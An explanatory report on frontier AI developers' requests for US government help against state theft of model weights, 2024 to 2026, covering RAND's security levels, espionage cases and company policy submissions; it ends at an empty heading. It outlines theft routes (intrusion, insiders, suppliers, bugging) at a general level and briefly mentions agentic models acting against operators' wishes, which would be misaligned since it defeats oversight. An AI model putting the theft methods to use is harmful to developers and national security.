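# Frontier AI developers' requests for government security assistance, 2024 to 2026

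## Why would an AI company need a government's help to protect its models?

Frontier AI developers train the most capable AI models. They are chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI (later SpaceXAI). Between 2024 and 2026, several of them said publicly that they wanted government help defending their models against foreign states' spies and hackers. The dealings, mostly in the United States, concern permission for company staff to read secret intelligence, warnings about particular attackers, standards for secure data centers, and the conditions officials attach to such help. Much of this is not public, and the available record consists of company and government documents, court filings, and press reports based on unnamed sources.

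An ordinary software company hires its own security staff and buys security products. An AI developer might want more than that, partly because of what a thief would try to steal.

### What a thief would take

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of numbers called weights. The developer trains the model by running enormous quantities of data through it and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its output. When training ends, the weights contain nearly everything the company paid for. They take up terabytes but would fit on a few ordinary hard drives, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

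Model weights are attractive to thieves because they cost far more to make than to use. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Besides the weights, a thief would need only computers to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

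Anthropic (2025), answering a White House request for advice on AI policy, projected that by 2027 training a single frontier model would take computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. It also gave a reason why states in particular might steal a model. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries. A government in one of those countries can get around the restriction by stealing a model trained on such chips, because it gains the product of computing power it cannot easily buy. Anthropic argued that the theft of even one frontier model could badly damage the whole system of export controls.

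Developers also can't supervise how a stolen copy is used, because the systems they use to detect misuse and block some requests run on their own servers.

Stealing a model saves a rival the cost of developing it, but the rival still lacks the methods, data and staff to build the next one, and models age fast. The argument for protecting weights also doesn't apply to companies that publish theirs for anyone to download, since RAND saw no point in guarding particular copies of a public file. And a rival can get part of the benefit without a break-in by putting large numbers of questions to a model and training another on the answers, a technique known as distillation.

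RAND counted one certain case and arguably a second in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly: Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. People with legitimate access appear to have been the source in both cases, and no one has reported that a foreign intelligence service was involved.

### How a state could reach the weights

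RAND listed 38 ways to get at model weights, in nine categories, and found evidence that attackers had already used the great majority of them against real targets. The main routes for a state attacker (a hacker, spy or recruited insider working for a government) are these.

Remote intrusion is the most familiar way to steal a model's weights. Attackers steal a password, trick an employee into opening a file, or exploit a flaw in software. The most valuable flaws are "zero-days", which the software's maker has not yet discovered. A criminal might pay heavily for one. A large state finds or buys them in bulk and reuses them across many operations, so attacking one more company costs it little extra. RAND cited Operation Aurora, a campaign that used targeted phishing to take trade secrets from Google and other leading US companies. An intruder can avoid the main defenses if an engineer has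 left a less secure copy of the weights elsewhere on the network.

A state can also gain access to a company's models through its employees, by bribing or blackmailing them or by getting its own candidate hired. It can pressure the company as a whole too, for instance through an investor. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about a good deal, but they broadly agreed that insiders were a serious danger.

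Attackers can also use a third route, the developer's suppliers. A developer depends on other firms' chips, cloud services and networking equipment, and on software libraries that outside programmers wrote. An attacker who compromises any of these may get into the developer's systems through a product or service the company itself approved.

Attackers can also use physical access and eavesdropping. RAND's examples range from a $180 USB cable that gives an outsider full remote control of the connected device to an armed break-in. They also include hidden microphones, wiretaps, and equipment that reads the electrical or radio signals leaking from a computer. Disconnecting a machine from the internet helps, but RAND also lists ways to bypass that protection.

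Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for criminals and amateurs but feasible for states. A company that prepares only for the attackers it usually faces will tend to leave those eight uncovered. Strength in one area also does not make up for weakness in another, because excellent network security does not stop an employee from carrying the data out.

RAND also gave a reason to think that companies underestimate the threat from states. The most advanced intruders usually stay hidden for years, and many of the national security officials interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If so, security teams that learn from published incidents see a skewed sample. This evidence is secret, however, and comes from people whose job is to worry about such attacks. RAND's feasibility scores are also rough averages of expert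 opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the methods that only states use.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to give companies and officials a common vocabulary. Each level is defined by the attacker it should stop, and RAND listed the measures it judged to be the minimum for each.

| Level | Attackers the level should stop | Some of the measures |
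|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat program |
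| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret material, eight independent layers |

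Confidential computing, in the fourth row, uses hardware to keep data encrypted or isolated even while a chip processes it. In 2024 it was not yet ready for production use with large models.

The wording weakens from SL4, where a system "can likely thwart" its attackers, to SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

RAND wrote only briefly about SL5 and governments, saying that achieving SL5 "is currently not possible" and that realizing all of its measures "will likely require assistance from the national security community". The second statement has since been influential, although RAND named no agency or form of assistance there and placed government action in general outside the scope of the study.

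The surrounding pages suggest RAND's reasoning. A commercial model has to answer customers over the internet, and RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products could defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. SL5 would need new devices that let a model answer questions while making its weights physically hard to extract. RAND left out measures that depended on unsolved research, so the obstacle was development work, which it thought might take about five years and might not happen unless somebody asked for it. The Top Secret standard is a more direct reason to involve government, because governments write the rules for handling such material.

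RAND holds that state help makes the difference at the top of the scale, but its own experts were split. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, in which case a developer could manage by itself. Others thought no system could ever be much of an obstacle to the most capable states, in which case an agency's assistance would achieve little. The case for government help is strongest if the truth lies between these views, as RAND concluded, but no public evidence settles the question.

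Developers can do much of the work of protecting their models without government help. RAND's 2024 list of urgent measures included gathering all copies of the weights into a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and setting up programs to detect insider threats. RAND judged most of the measures feasible within about a year and found that developers had not yet carried out the full list.

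No frontier developer appears to publish a rating of itself on RAND's scale. In *Security*, an undated talk on data centers and model weights that the research organization FAR.AI put online, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. The speaker stressed that this was a personal estimate and that nobody states the levels publicly. Anthropic uses its own scale, the AI Safety Levels. One of its risk reports lists the security of model weights among the protections for models at the third level, ASL-3, which covers models that need stronger safeguards. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is not defined to match RAND's SL3. When Anthropic first applied ASL-3, in May 2025, its policy's scope excluded state programs that target Anthropic specifically.

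*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 paper, is a first attempt to turn RAND's description of the top security level into a standard for AI data centers.

### The cases on record

Public evidence that spies are interested in these companies is limited compared with how much people discuss the threat. The three cases cited most often differ considerably in how well established they are.

In July 2024 *The New York Times*, citing unnamed people who knew of the incident, reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but reportedly did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public. They also did not inform the FBI, because they believed the hacker was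 a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They may well have been right, but a company on its own has few means of checking whether a hacker has such ties.

In the second case, which is in court, OpenAI found an audio recorder in a conference room at its San Francisco offices on September 30, 2026. The recorder was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report, the company traced the device to one of its engineers, a Saudi national, partly by using its own AI models. It called in the FBI and fired the engineer, and agents arrested him on October 9. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors say company leaders and government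 officials used the room for confidential meetings.

The purpose of the recorder remains unproven. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) reports both sides' claims. Prosecutors allege that the engineer was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried to recruit him to an AI venture in the kingdom, and that a Saudi military official paid for his family's flight out of the country after the arrest. His lawyers say that he booked the family's trip for paternity leave more than two weeks before he allegedly installed the devices, and that he was about to become a US citizen. He is charged with unlawful interception of oral communications, not espionage, and faces up to five years in prison.

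Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first kept the engineer in custody as a flight risk, then on November 24 ordered his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The Justice Department asked the next day to revoke the release, citing the engineer's communications with Saudi officials, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on December 3. So far the case shows an alleged insider with a microphone, and the link to a government is the prosecutors' theory.

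The third comes from Anthropic. In its filing with the US securities regulator before selling shares in November 2026, the company wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the passage and notes a further warning that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. The claim carries some weight because a company is legally liable for false statements in such a filing. But companies list every risk they can think of in these filings, and the quoted sentence gives no number or country. A false identity also does not prove that an applicant wanted model weights. US prosecutors have brought several cases over North Koreans who took remote technology jobs under other people's names, and many of those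 workers seem to have been after the salary.

None of the three cases involves a known theft of model weights by a state. By RAND's reasoning, this offers little reassurance, because a successful theft would tend to stay hidden, perhaps even from the victim.

### What a government has that a company lacks

A government can sometimes learn of an attack while it is being planned, whereas a company sees it only when it reaches the company's own network, if at all. In the United States, this work falls to the Intelligence Community, the group of intelligence agencies overseen by the Director of National Intelligence. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad. Either might learn that a foreign intelligence service is targeting a particular developer, or which software flaw the service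 intends to use. Both agencies also share information with their counterparts in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, under an arrangement known as the Five Eyes.

Governments can also look much further into a person's past than private employers can. An employer can confirm a candidate's jobs and degrees and search court records. Before a government grants a security clearance, which allows a person to receive secret information, investigators can question former colleagues and neighbors, ask about foreign relatives and finances, and search files that employers may not open. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, carries out most of these investigations in the United States. It also handles facility clearances, which determine whether a company may hold or work with secret material. These checks would appeal to a developer worried about planted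 employees, though some people with clearances have become spies.

The government also has legal powers that companies lack. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is responsible for catching foreign spies inside the United States, and it can obtain warrants, monitor suspects with a court's approval and make arrests. In the OpenAI case, the company found the recorder, identified a suspect and put a camera in the room without outside help, but it could then do little more than fire the engineer. The WhatsApp messages with a Saudi royal and the account of who paid for the plane tickets appeared in the government's filings. Even with that material, prosecutors had not persuaded the magistrate judge that they had an espionage case.

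The government's last advantage is experience. The NSA protects the networks that carry the US government's secrets, and the Department of Energy guards the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Both have spent decades on problems that AI developers met only recently, such as running large computers with no connection to the outside world. Still, RAND's examples of well-funded organizations that suffered severe breaches include the NSA and the CIA, which both lost control of their own hacking tools. The agencies' methods are the best available, but a developer that copied them would still not be safe.

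Some government help involves no classified information. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards, including widely used ones for computer security. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, warns companies about current attacks and publishes guidance, some of which RAND used in its security levels. Any company can download most of what NIST and CISA produce. But what the NSA, the CIA and the FBI know about a particular attacker is often classified, and a developer's security chief generally cannot read it without a clearance.

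## What have the companies asked for?

Frontier developers' public papers to Washington deal mainly with electricity, export rules, copyright and government contracts. Requests for security help usually take up a paragraph or two and cover three kinds of measures. Some would keep state attackers away from model weights and research secrets. Others would help a company notice customers who use its models to cause harm, for instance by writing malicious software. The rest would make it easier to sell models to federal agencies. One measure can serve several of these purposes. A security clearance, for example, lets an engineer read warnings about foreign hackers and work on a Pentagon contract.

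### Altman's article of July 2024

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in The Washington Post on July 25, 2024, that either the United States and its allies or authoritarian governments would shape the future of AI. He recommended four steps: strong security measures, far more infrastructure, a clear policy on exports and foreign investment, and new international arrangements for setting norms (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms*).

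Altman put security first, but in the passage quoted in Business Insider's *Sam Altman says the US has to do 4 things* (2024), he did not directly ask the government for it. He said American AI firms and industry "need to craft robust security measures", including advances in cyber defense and data center security that would stop hackers from stealing key intellectual property. In the next step, he wanted policymakers to work with companies on data centers and power plants.

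GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* treats Altman's whole article as a set of requests, including more security and funding for data centers. That is a reasonable reading of an article aimed at Washington, but in his quoted words on security, Altman does not name an agency or a form of assistance, and he leaves the work to the companies.

### Amodei and the "$100 million secrets"

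More specific requests came when the government invited them. On February 6, 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what to include in a new AI Action Plan, with comments due by March 15. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) described the big companies as hoping to shape policy as the new administration turned from caution to acceleration. According to Just Security, respondents included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with think tanks, trade groups and media organizations.

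Anthropic answered on March 6. Four days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke about the submission at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025), he put industrial espionage third among his security concerns, after export controls on chips and government testing of models. He said that China was known for large-scale industrial espionage and that Anthropic was improving its own defenses, but that "more help from the U.S. government" in defending companies was very important.

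Amodei was talking about algorithmic secrets rather than model weights. These are methods that make training cheaper or better, and he described some as worth $100 million and only "a few lines of code" long. The difference affects what kind of help would work. Weights run to terabytes, so a company can slow a thief down by limiting how fast data leaves its machines. That limit doesn't protect a few lines of code, which an employee can memorize. To protect such secrets, a company has to know whom it is hiring and who has been approaching its staff, and the FBI and the intelligence agencies have information about both that it lacks.

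He was sure that people were trying to steal such secrets, and added that "they may be succeeding". He gave no examples, and his company stood to benefit from the help. He did not say on stage what the government should do, but the written submission does.

### Anthropic's eight recommendations

Anthropic gave one section of its ten-page letter to the security of American AI laboratories and ended it with a list of eight measures.

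The first request on the list is for classified and unclassified channels for sharing threat intelligence between frontier developers and the Intelligence Community. Anthropic compared them to information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), through which companies in one industry exchange warnings of attacks with each other and with the government. Banks and electricity companies have had such centers for years. A classified channel can carry what an agency has learned by spying, but only to people with clearances and a suitable room to read it in. Engineers can receive a suspicious internet address directly through an unclassified channel and block it. Anthropic wanted both channels to cover malicious use of models as well as ordinary hacking, and it wanted companies to contribute intelligence as well as receive it.

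Anthropic also asked for systematic collaboration between developers and intelligence agencies, including the Five Eyes partners, to monitor adversaries' AI capabilities. It asked the government to make adversaries' AI development a top priority for intelligence collection and analysis. Agencies have a limited number of linguists, analysts and sources, so giving AI a higher priority would leave fewer for other subjects. Anthropic's stated reasons were strategic warning and support for export controls. Neither measure protects developers directly, since knowing how capable a Chinese model is does not keep intruders out of an American developer's servers. They could help indirectly, because an agency that watches a foreign laboratory closely may notice stolen American work there.

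The only reason given for requesting faster security clearances for industry professionals was that they would "aid collaboration". Much of the other assistance requested depends on these clearances. If nobody at a company may read secret material, the company cannot use the classified channel or take part in the joint monitoring.

Anthropic asked NIST, the standards agency, for new cyber and physical security standards specifically for the computer clusters that train AI models and those that run them for customers. The clusters that serve customers are harder to secure because they are open to the internet. Anthropic also asked for technical standards for confidential computing, which RAND had judged a year earlier to be unready for production use with large models. A common standard would give chipmakers a target and let buyers check their claims, but the engineering would still have to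 be done.

Anthropic proposed that federal buyers set security requirements for the AI systems they use, as an incentive for developers to improve their security. Of the companies' requests, this was the most likely to cost them money. The requirements would favor developers that had already spent heavily on security, and Anthropic presumably considered itself one of them. Still, government purchasing is a common way to raise security standards without passing a law. It influences only companies that want government customers.

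Finally, Anthropic asked that the Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence study the security that highly agentic models might eventually need. These models carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, much as an employee would. Anthropic wanted "sufficient control over" them as well as security for them, which covers the risk of a model acting against its operators' wishes in addition to the risk of theft.

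Other requests in the letter also relate to theft. Anthropic asked for export restrictions on certain model weights. It wanted countries at high risk of chip smuggling to sign agreements with the United States before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. It also asked for 50 gigawatts of new power, warning that developers who moved abroad for cheap electricity might expose their weights to theft or to pressure from the host government. Amodei made the same point at the Council, saying that a host country could "abscond with a datacenter".

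Anthropic asked the government to guard against misuse by keeping the AI Safety Institute, giving evaluators classified computing facilities, and having NIST work with the intelligence agencies on tests for dangerous abilities. It cited its own finding that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered most questions about biological weapons even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. Anthropic also asked the Pentagon and the Intelligence Community to use all their existing powers to buy AI faster, and it wanted a joint working group to revise purchasing rules.

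Anthropic did not make regulation a condition of its eight security measures. In its conclusion, it suggested that the government encourage companies to share more about how they build and test models and how they prevent theft, and it favored a common standard for these disclosures. It also said that if evidence showed AI posed critical national security risks, the government should require developers to test for them.

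### OpenAI's bargain

OpenAI filed a week later, on March 13, in a submission signed by Lehane (2025), its vice president for global affairs. It proposed a voluntary partnership in which threat intelligence was one part of an exchange. The government would receive "learnings and access, where appropriate", and in return would relieve companies of the AI laws then moving through state legislatures. OpenAI counted 781 such bills introduced that year.

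The Department of Commerce would oversee the arrangement, perhaps through a remodeled AI Safety Institute. Companies would get a single "front door" to the federal government, an office that combines expertise from the national security and economic agencies. This could spare a developer worried about an intrusion from having to deal separately with the FBI, the NSA, CISA and the Pentagon.

A participating company would let the government see its most advanced capabilities and the risks it had found, and could test its models on the secure premises of federal agencies. The government would supply tools and classified threat intelligence. OpenAI wanted these to address risks that AI models make worse, such as hacking or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and risks from nation states, giving economic espionage by China as an example. Companies would also get easier routes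 to government contracts, protection for the information they shared, and protection from liability, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models.

OpenAI cited SB 1047 as an example of those rules. The California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to protect them against unauthorized access, among many other duties. OpenAI was asking for federal help against theft while seeking an exemption from the kind of state law that would have required it to guard against theft. A company can want good security without wanting to answer to fifty state legislatures for it. But the exemption would have removed one of the few legal pressures on developers that neglect security, and a voluntary partnership puts no pressure on developers that stay out.

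There is a case for the exchange, since companies otherwise have little reason to show officials their unreleased work and they value relief from differing state rules. OpenAI also argued that state laws bind American firms more tightly than Chinese ones. The case for including threat intelligence is weaker. If Chinese intelligence is trying to steal a model that matters to national security, the government has its own reasons to warn the developer, regardless of state law. OpenAI also conceded in a footnote that only Congress can override state laws, so no agency could have granted the government's main concession by itself.

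OpenAI's submission also asked the government to speed up facility clearances for frontier developers "committed to supporting national security", a process it said can take a year or longer. Companies needed these clearances to take on secret contracts, including pilot projects and custom models trained with classified data, for tasks such as analyzing satellite imagery or classified nuclear work. For much of this work, agencies would need to hold the model weights on their own premises. OpenAI wanted the government to fund the projects and the computing power. Anthropic had instead asked for clearances for individuals, so that they could collaborate with intelligence agencies.

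OpenAI also wanted a facility clearance to count toward faster approval under FedRAMP, the federal program that vets cloud services. It wrote that this approval took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial customers. A clearance would therefore also have helped OpenAI make unclassified sales.

OpenAI dealt with the physical security of weights mostly under export policy. The Commerce Department's "diffusion rule" of January 2025 had sorted countries into three tiers according to how freely they could buy advanced American chips. OpenAI suggested that data centers in friendly countries could be required to meet constantly updated standards for cybersecurity, model weight security and personnel security, and that operators should not use Chinese equipment. It showed little enthusiasm for export controls on the weights themselves, which Anthropic favored, and said that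 such controls, "if any", should not get in the way of spreading American models.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Frontier Model Forum

Google raised the same subjects more briefly in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), dated the same day as OpenAI's paper. Google wrote that expanded threat sharing with industry would help disrupt both attacks on AI and attackers' use of AI. It also suggested joint research with the government on data center security, chip security and confidential computing, and pilot projects modeled on a Pentagon research agency's AI Cyber Challenge.

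Google did not ask for clearances or a special channel to the Intelligence Community. It may need them less than the younger companies do. Google has dealt with state hackers since Operation Aurora, runs its own cloud, and owns Mandiant, which tracks such attackers. It wanted NIST to continue its security work on frontier models and develop guidelines on security protocols. It opposed disclosure rules that might show adversaries how to get around a model's protections.

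Like OpenAI, Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier AI, but it did not offer access to its models in exchange. Its requests on sales were longer than those on security: simpler accreditation, reuse of other agencies' approvals, and rules that make it easier for agencies to switch cloud suppliers.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, recommended investment in the science of testing AI, cooperation with Britain's AI Security Institute, test facilities at places such as Sandia National Laboratories, and voluntary evaluations of models by government experts. It did not ask for help against theft, though one of its own working groups deals with securing frontier models. The information-sharing it mentioned was among national security agencies, to manage the risks of advanced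 AI, and it did not mention clearances or warnings to companies.

A joint paper tends to contain only what every member can accept, and the Forum's members have different interests. Meta had published the weights of its main models, so it had less use for government help in keeping weights secret. Anthropic, another member, had asked for eight security measures a week earlier. The Forum's paper is therefore weak evidence of what Meta or Microsoft wanted for themselves.

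Meta also filed comments. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* compared them with those of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and found sensible suggestions alongside long lists of laws and liabilities the companies hoped to avoid. It noted that OpenAI and Meta had both used the rise of DeepSeek to justify policies they were already lobbying for. This criticism is fair but incomplete, and it is a reason to examine which requests would improve security. A clearance that lets a company's security chief read a warning could be useful even if the request came from lobbyists.

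### How the requests changed in 2026

By 2026 the companies were asking for different things, partly because AI had become good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws that officials worried about who could use it. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a limited group of organizations for that reason. OpenAI took a more open approach, and in April 2026 it explained what role it wanted the government to have.

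OpenAI made its requests in the coordination part of *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026). It wanted faster sharing of operational intelligence about attackers, including their infrastructure, tools, methods, targets and ways of getting around a model's safeguards. It suggested that the government take the lead in setting up a real-time coordination hub, where AI companies, cloud providers and others could exchange warnings and respond quickly. It also wanted to work through existing government channels for cyber defense and to share information with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum.

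In March 2025 OpenAI wanted classified intelligence partly to defend itself against Chinese espionage. It later wanted intelligence to detect misuse sooner, adjust its safeguards, and point trusted defenders toward the worst threats. It also wanted officials to help choose which agencies, industries and infrastructure should get its most capable tools first. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told CNN in an interview carried by KION that the company did not want to decide alone who gets access.

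In a separate part of the plan, OpenAI described preventing theft as its own job. It listed tighter access controls, separation of sensitive systems, closer monitoring and checks on suppliers, and it had brought in outside organizations to test its defenses. It also promised to treat insider threats as seriously as outside intrusions. Five months later, staff found the recorder in its conference room. The plan gave the government no role in these measures, but it was about the nation's cyber defense, so the omission does not prove that OpenAI no longer wanted government help with its own security.

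An open letter on collective cyber defense that OpenAI published in 2026 makes similar requests. It calls on governments to share threat intelligence that defenders can act on, fund defense for essential services that cannot afford it, and impose consequences on attackers. Such consequences could deter thieves as well as other hackers, but the letter focuses mainly on hospitals, water utilities and local governments.

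On June 2, 2026, OpenAI went further and proposed that federal law require companies to protect unreleased model weights with cybersecurity and insider-threat measures. This requirement would not cover weights that a developer has published. OpenAI's legislative blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would also require companies to report unauthorized access to sensitive weights. Independent auditors would check compliance every year, and outside assessors would examine the security of frontier models, among other things.

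The blueprint therefore reversed much of the 2025 bargain. Testing by CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, had been voluntary. The blueprint would make it compulsory before release for the most capable models, though CAISI could not block a release. OpenAI, which had asked for protection from liability in 2025, now opposed blanket exemptions but still wanted federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. The companies' side of the deal changed from access to binding obligations, modeled largely on recent and pending state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

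OpenAI still wanted the government to share classified intelligence, but now with CAISI. It said no company can match the government's access to secrets, and it wanted agencies to make their experts and data available to CAISI for testing models and to give CAISI classified computing facilities. OpenAI also asked for legal certainty so that companies could share threat intelligence with each other, since competing developers may fear antitrust suits if they cooperate too closely. According to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), it preferred the civilian CAISI over the NSA, which the White House had just put in charge of evaluating risks.

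Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary for the Institute for Security + Technology, found two problems that bear on theft. First, if Congress cancels state laws before federal standards exist, developers could be left for years with neither. Second, classified intelligence can contribute to testing only if agencies, evaluators and companies have clearances and data-sharing agreements, and Khan saw no usable arrangements of that kind. Khan thought sharing the intelligence could prove much harder than collecting it. The same difficulty would apply to the classified channels that Anthropic wanted in 2025.

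Anthropic was also moving toward regulation. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, it published a framework, with an essay from Amodei, that would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail tests. Khan compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. On July 27, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported. In asking for controls on distillation, he was seeking government help against a kind of copying that clearances do not prevent.

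### The requests sorted by purpose

The table groups the requests by the problem they would mainly solve. A few placements are judgment calls, because a threat intelligence channel can be used to report either a break-in or a misbehaving customer. The last column holds requests that fit none of the three problems.

| Who and when | Help against theft | Help against misuse | Help in selling to government | Other |
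|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, July 2024 | Better security, as a task for industry | None | None | Infrastructure, export policy, international bodies |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Intelligence channels, faster staff clearances, NIST cluster and confidential computing standards, security incentives in purchasing | The same channels; government testing of models | Faster federal purchasing | Joint monitoring of rivals, higher intelligence priority, study of agentic models, chip controls |
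| Lehane for OpenAI, March 2025 | Tools and classified intelligence on state espionage; security rules for data centers abroad | The same intelligence on weapons and hacking; testing on federal premises | Faster facility clearances and cloud approval; funding for custom models | Relief from state AI laws |
| Google, March 2025 | Wider threat sharing; joint research on data center and chip security | The same threat sharing; voluntary evaluations | Simpler accreditation and purchasing | Relief from state AI laws |
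| Frontier Model Forum, March 2025 | None | Testing by government experts | None | International standards |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | None from government | Faster threat intelligence; a real-time hub | None | Help in choosing priority users |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | A legal duty on developers to protect unreleased weights | Compulsory testing; legal certainty for sharing between companies | A ban on unevaluated models in federal systems | Relief from state AI laws; chip controls |
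| Amodei, July 2026 | Controls on distillation | Mandatory testing | None | Chip controls |

Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for faster clearances, Anthropic to help prevent theft and OpenAI to help with sales. OpenAI's 2026 proposal to keep unevaluated models out of federal systems is a safety rule, but it would also favor developers that can afford evaluation, including OpenAI.

Anthropic's March 2025 letter remains the fullest public request for help against theft, and the only one that combines warnings, clearances and technical standards for the machines that hold the weights. OpenAI's requests that month covered less of the problem and came with conditions. The later papers mostly treat theft as something developers should prevent, either voluntarily or because a law requires it.

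### What no company asked for

None of these papers contains a request for government help in reaching SL5 or mentions RAND's scale, although RAND had written that SL5 would probably require such help. The closest are Anthropic's request for cluster standards and Google's for joint research. No company asked the government to build or guard a data center for its commercial models. OpenAI did want public money for AI infrastructure, through tax credits, loans, guarantees and a sovereign wealth fund, but to finance construction rather than security. The high-security data centers in the AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, were for military and intelligence use.

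The companies also did not ask for help in checking the people they hire, which government investigators can do far more thoroughly than an employer. Anthropic wanted clearances, which involve such checks, but only to let some staff read secrets, so most researchers would go unchecked. Asking for more would have been awkward because clearances ordinarily go only to US citizens and AI laboratories recruit worldwide. No company proposed compulsory clearances for AI research, which the NSA was considering by December 2026, according to press reports.

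No developer asked the NSA to test its network by attacking it. OpenAI's outside testers in 2026 were private organizations, and Anthropic wanted intelligence from the agencies but did not mention letting them inspect its systems. Inviting an intelligence agency into a company's computers would alarm many customers, particularly abroad.

A company that wanted such a test would have good reason to ask for it privately. OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum each stated that their 2025 submissions contained no confidential or proprietary information, so those submissions could not have described a particular weakness or a suspected spy. It is not publicly known whether the companies made such requests privately.

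## What did the 2025 AI Action Plan promise, and what became of the high-security data centers?

President Joe Biden promised frontier developers help against foreign spies in October 2024, before they sent the White House their requests in March 2025. Donald Trump left Biden's promise formally in place until June 2026, when he replaced it with his own.

### The promise of October 2024

In the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), an order to federal agencies, President Biden (2024) made it US policy to help American companies and universities protect their AI work from foreign intelligence services and, where necessary, "to provide appropriate Government assistance". Biden wrote that foreign states almost certainly wanted American AI work, and that they had pursued other research through joint projects, investments,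 insiders and hacking. He used the term "critical technical artifacts" for anything that would make a powerful AI capability much cheaper to recreate, obtain or use. Model weights fit that description, and so would the "few lines of code" that Dario Amodei later valued at $100 million.

Staff of the National Security Council and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 90 days to review intelligence priorities, to help agencies better spot foreign threats to the AI industry. The Director's office had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the likeliest ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them, and agencies then had to reduce those risks. Biden also told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States to consider whether a deal would expose AI training methods. A White House fact sheet in the archive of the American Presidency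 Project called collecting intelligence on competitors' operations against the American AI sector "a top-tier intelligence priority" and promised developers timely information on cybersecurity and counterintelligence.

Part of what Anthropic requested in March 2025 was therefore already policy, but Biden's memorandum did not cover the rest. It mentioned faster security clearances only as a way to bring AI experts into government. It also set no security standard for the data centers where companies train models.

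The review of intelligence priorities was due on January 22, 2025, two days after Biden left office, and the supply chain list was due on April 22. It is not publicly known whether officials finished either, and intelligence priorities are ordinarily secret.

Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI soon after taking office but let the memorandum, NSM-25, stand for another 16 months. On June 5, 2026, he signed a replacement, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), officials blamed the old memorandum for "ideological mandates" and for leaving the military dependent on single vendors, but did not criticize its protections for developers. Those protections lapsed with the rest, so developers now have to rely on what the new memorandum offers them.

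### What the Action Plan offered developers

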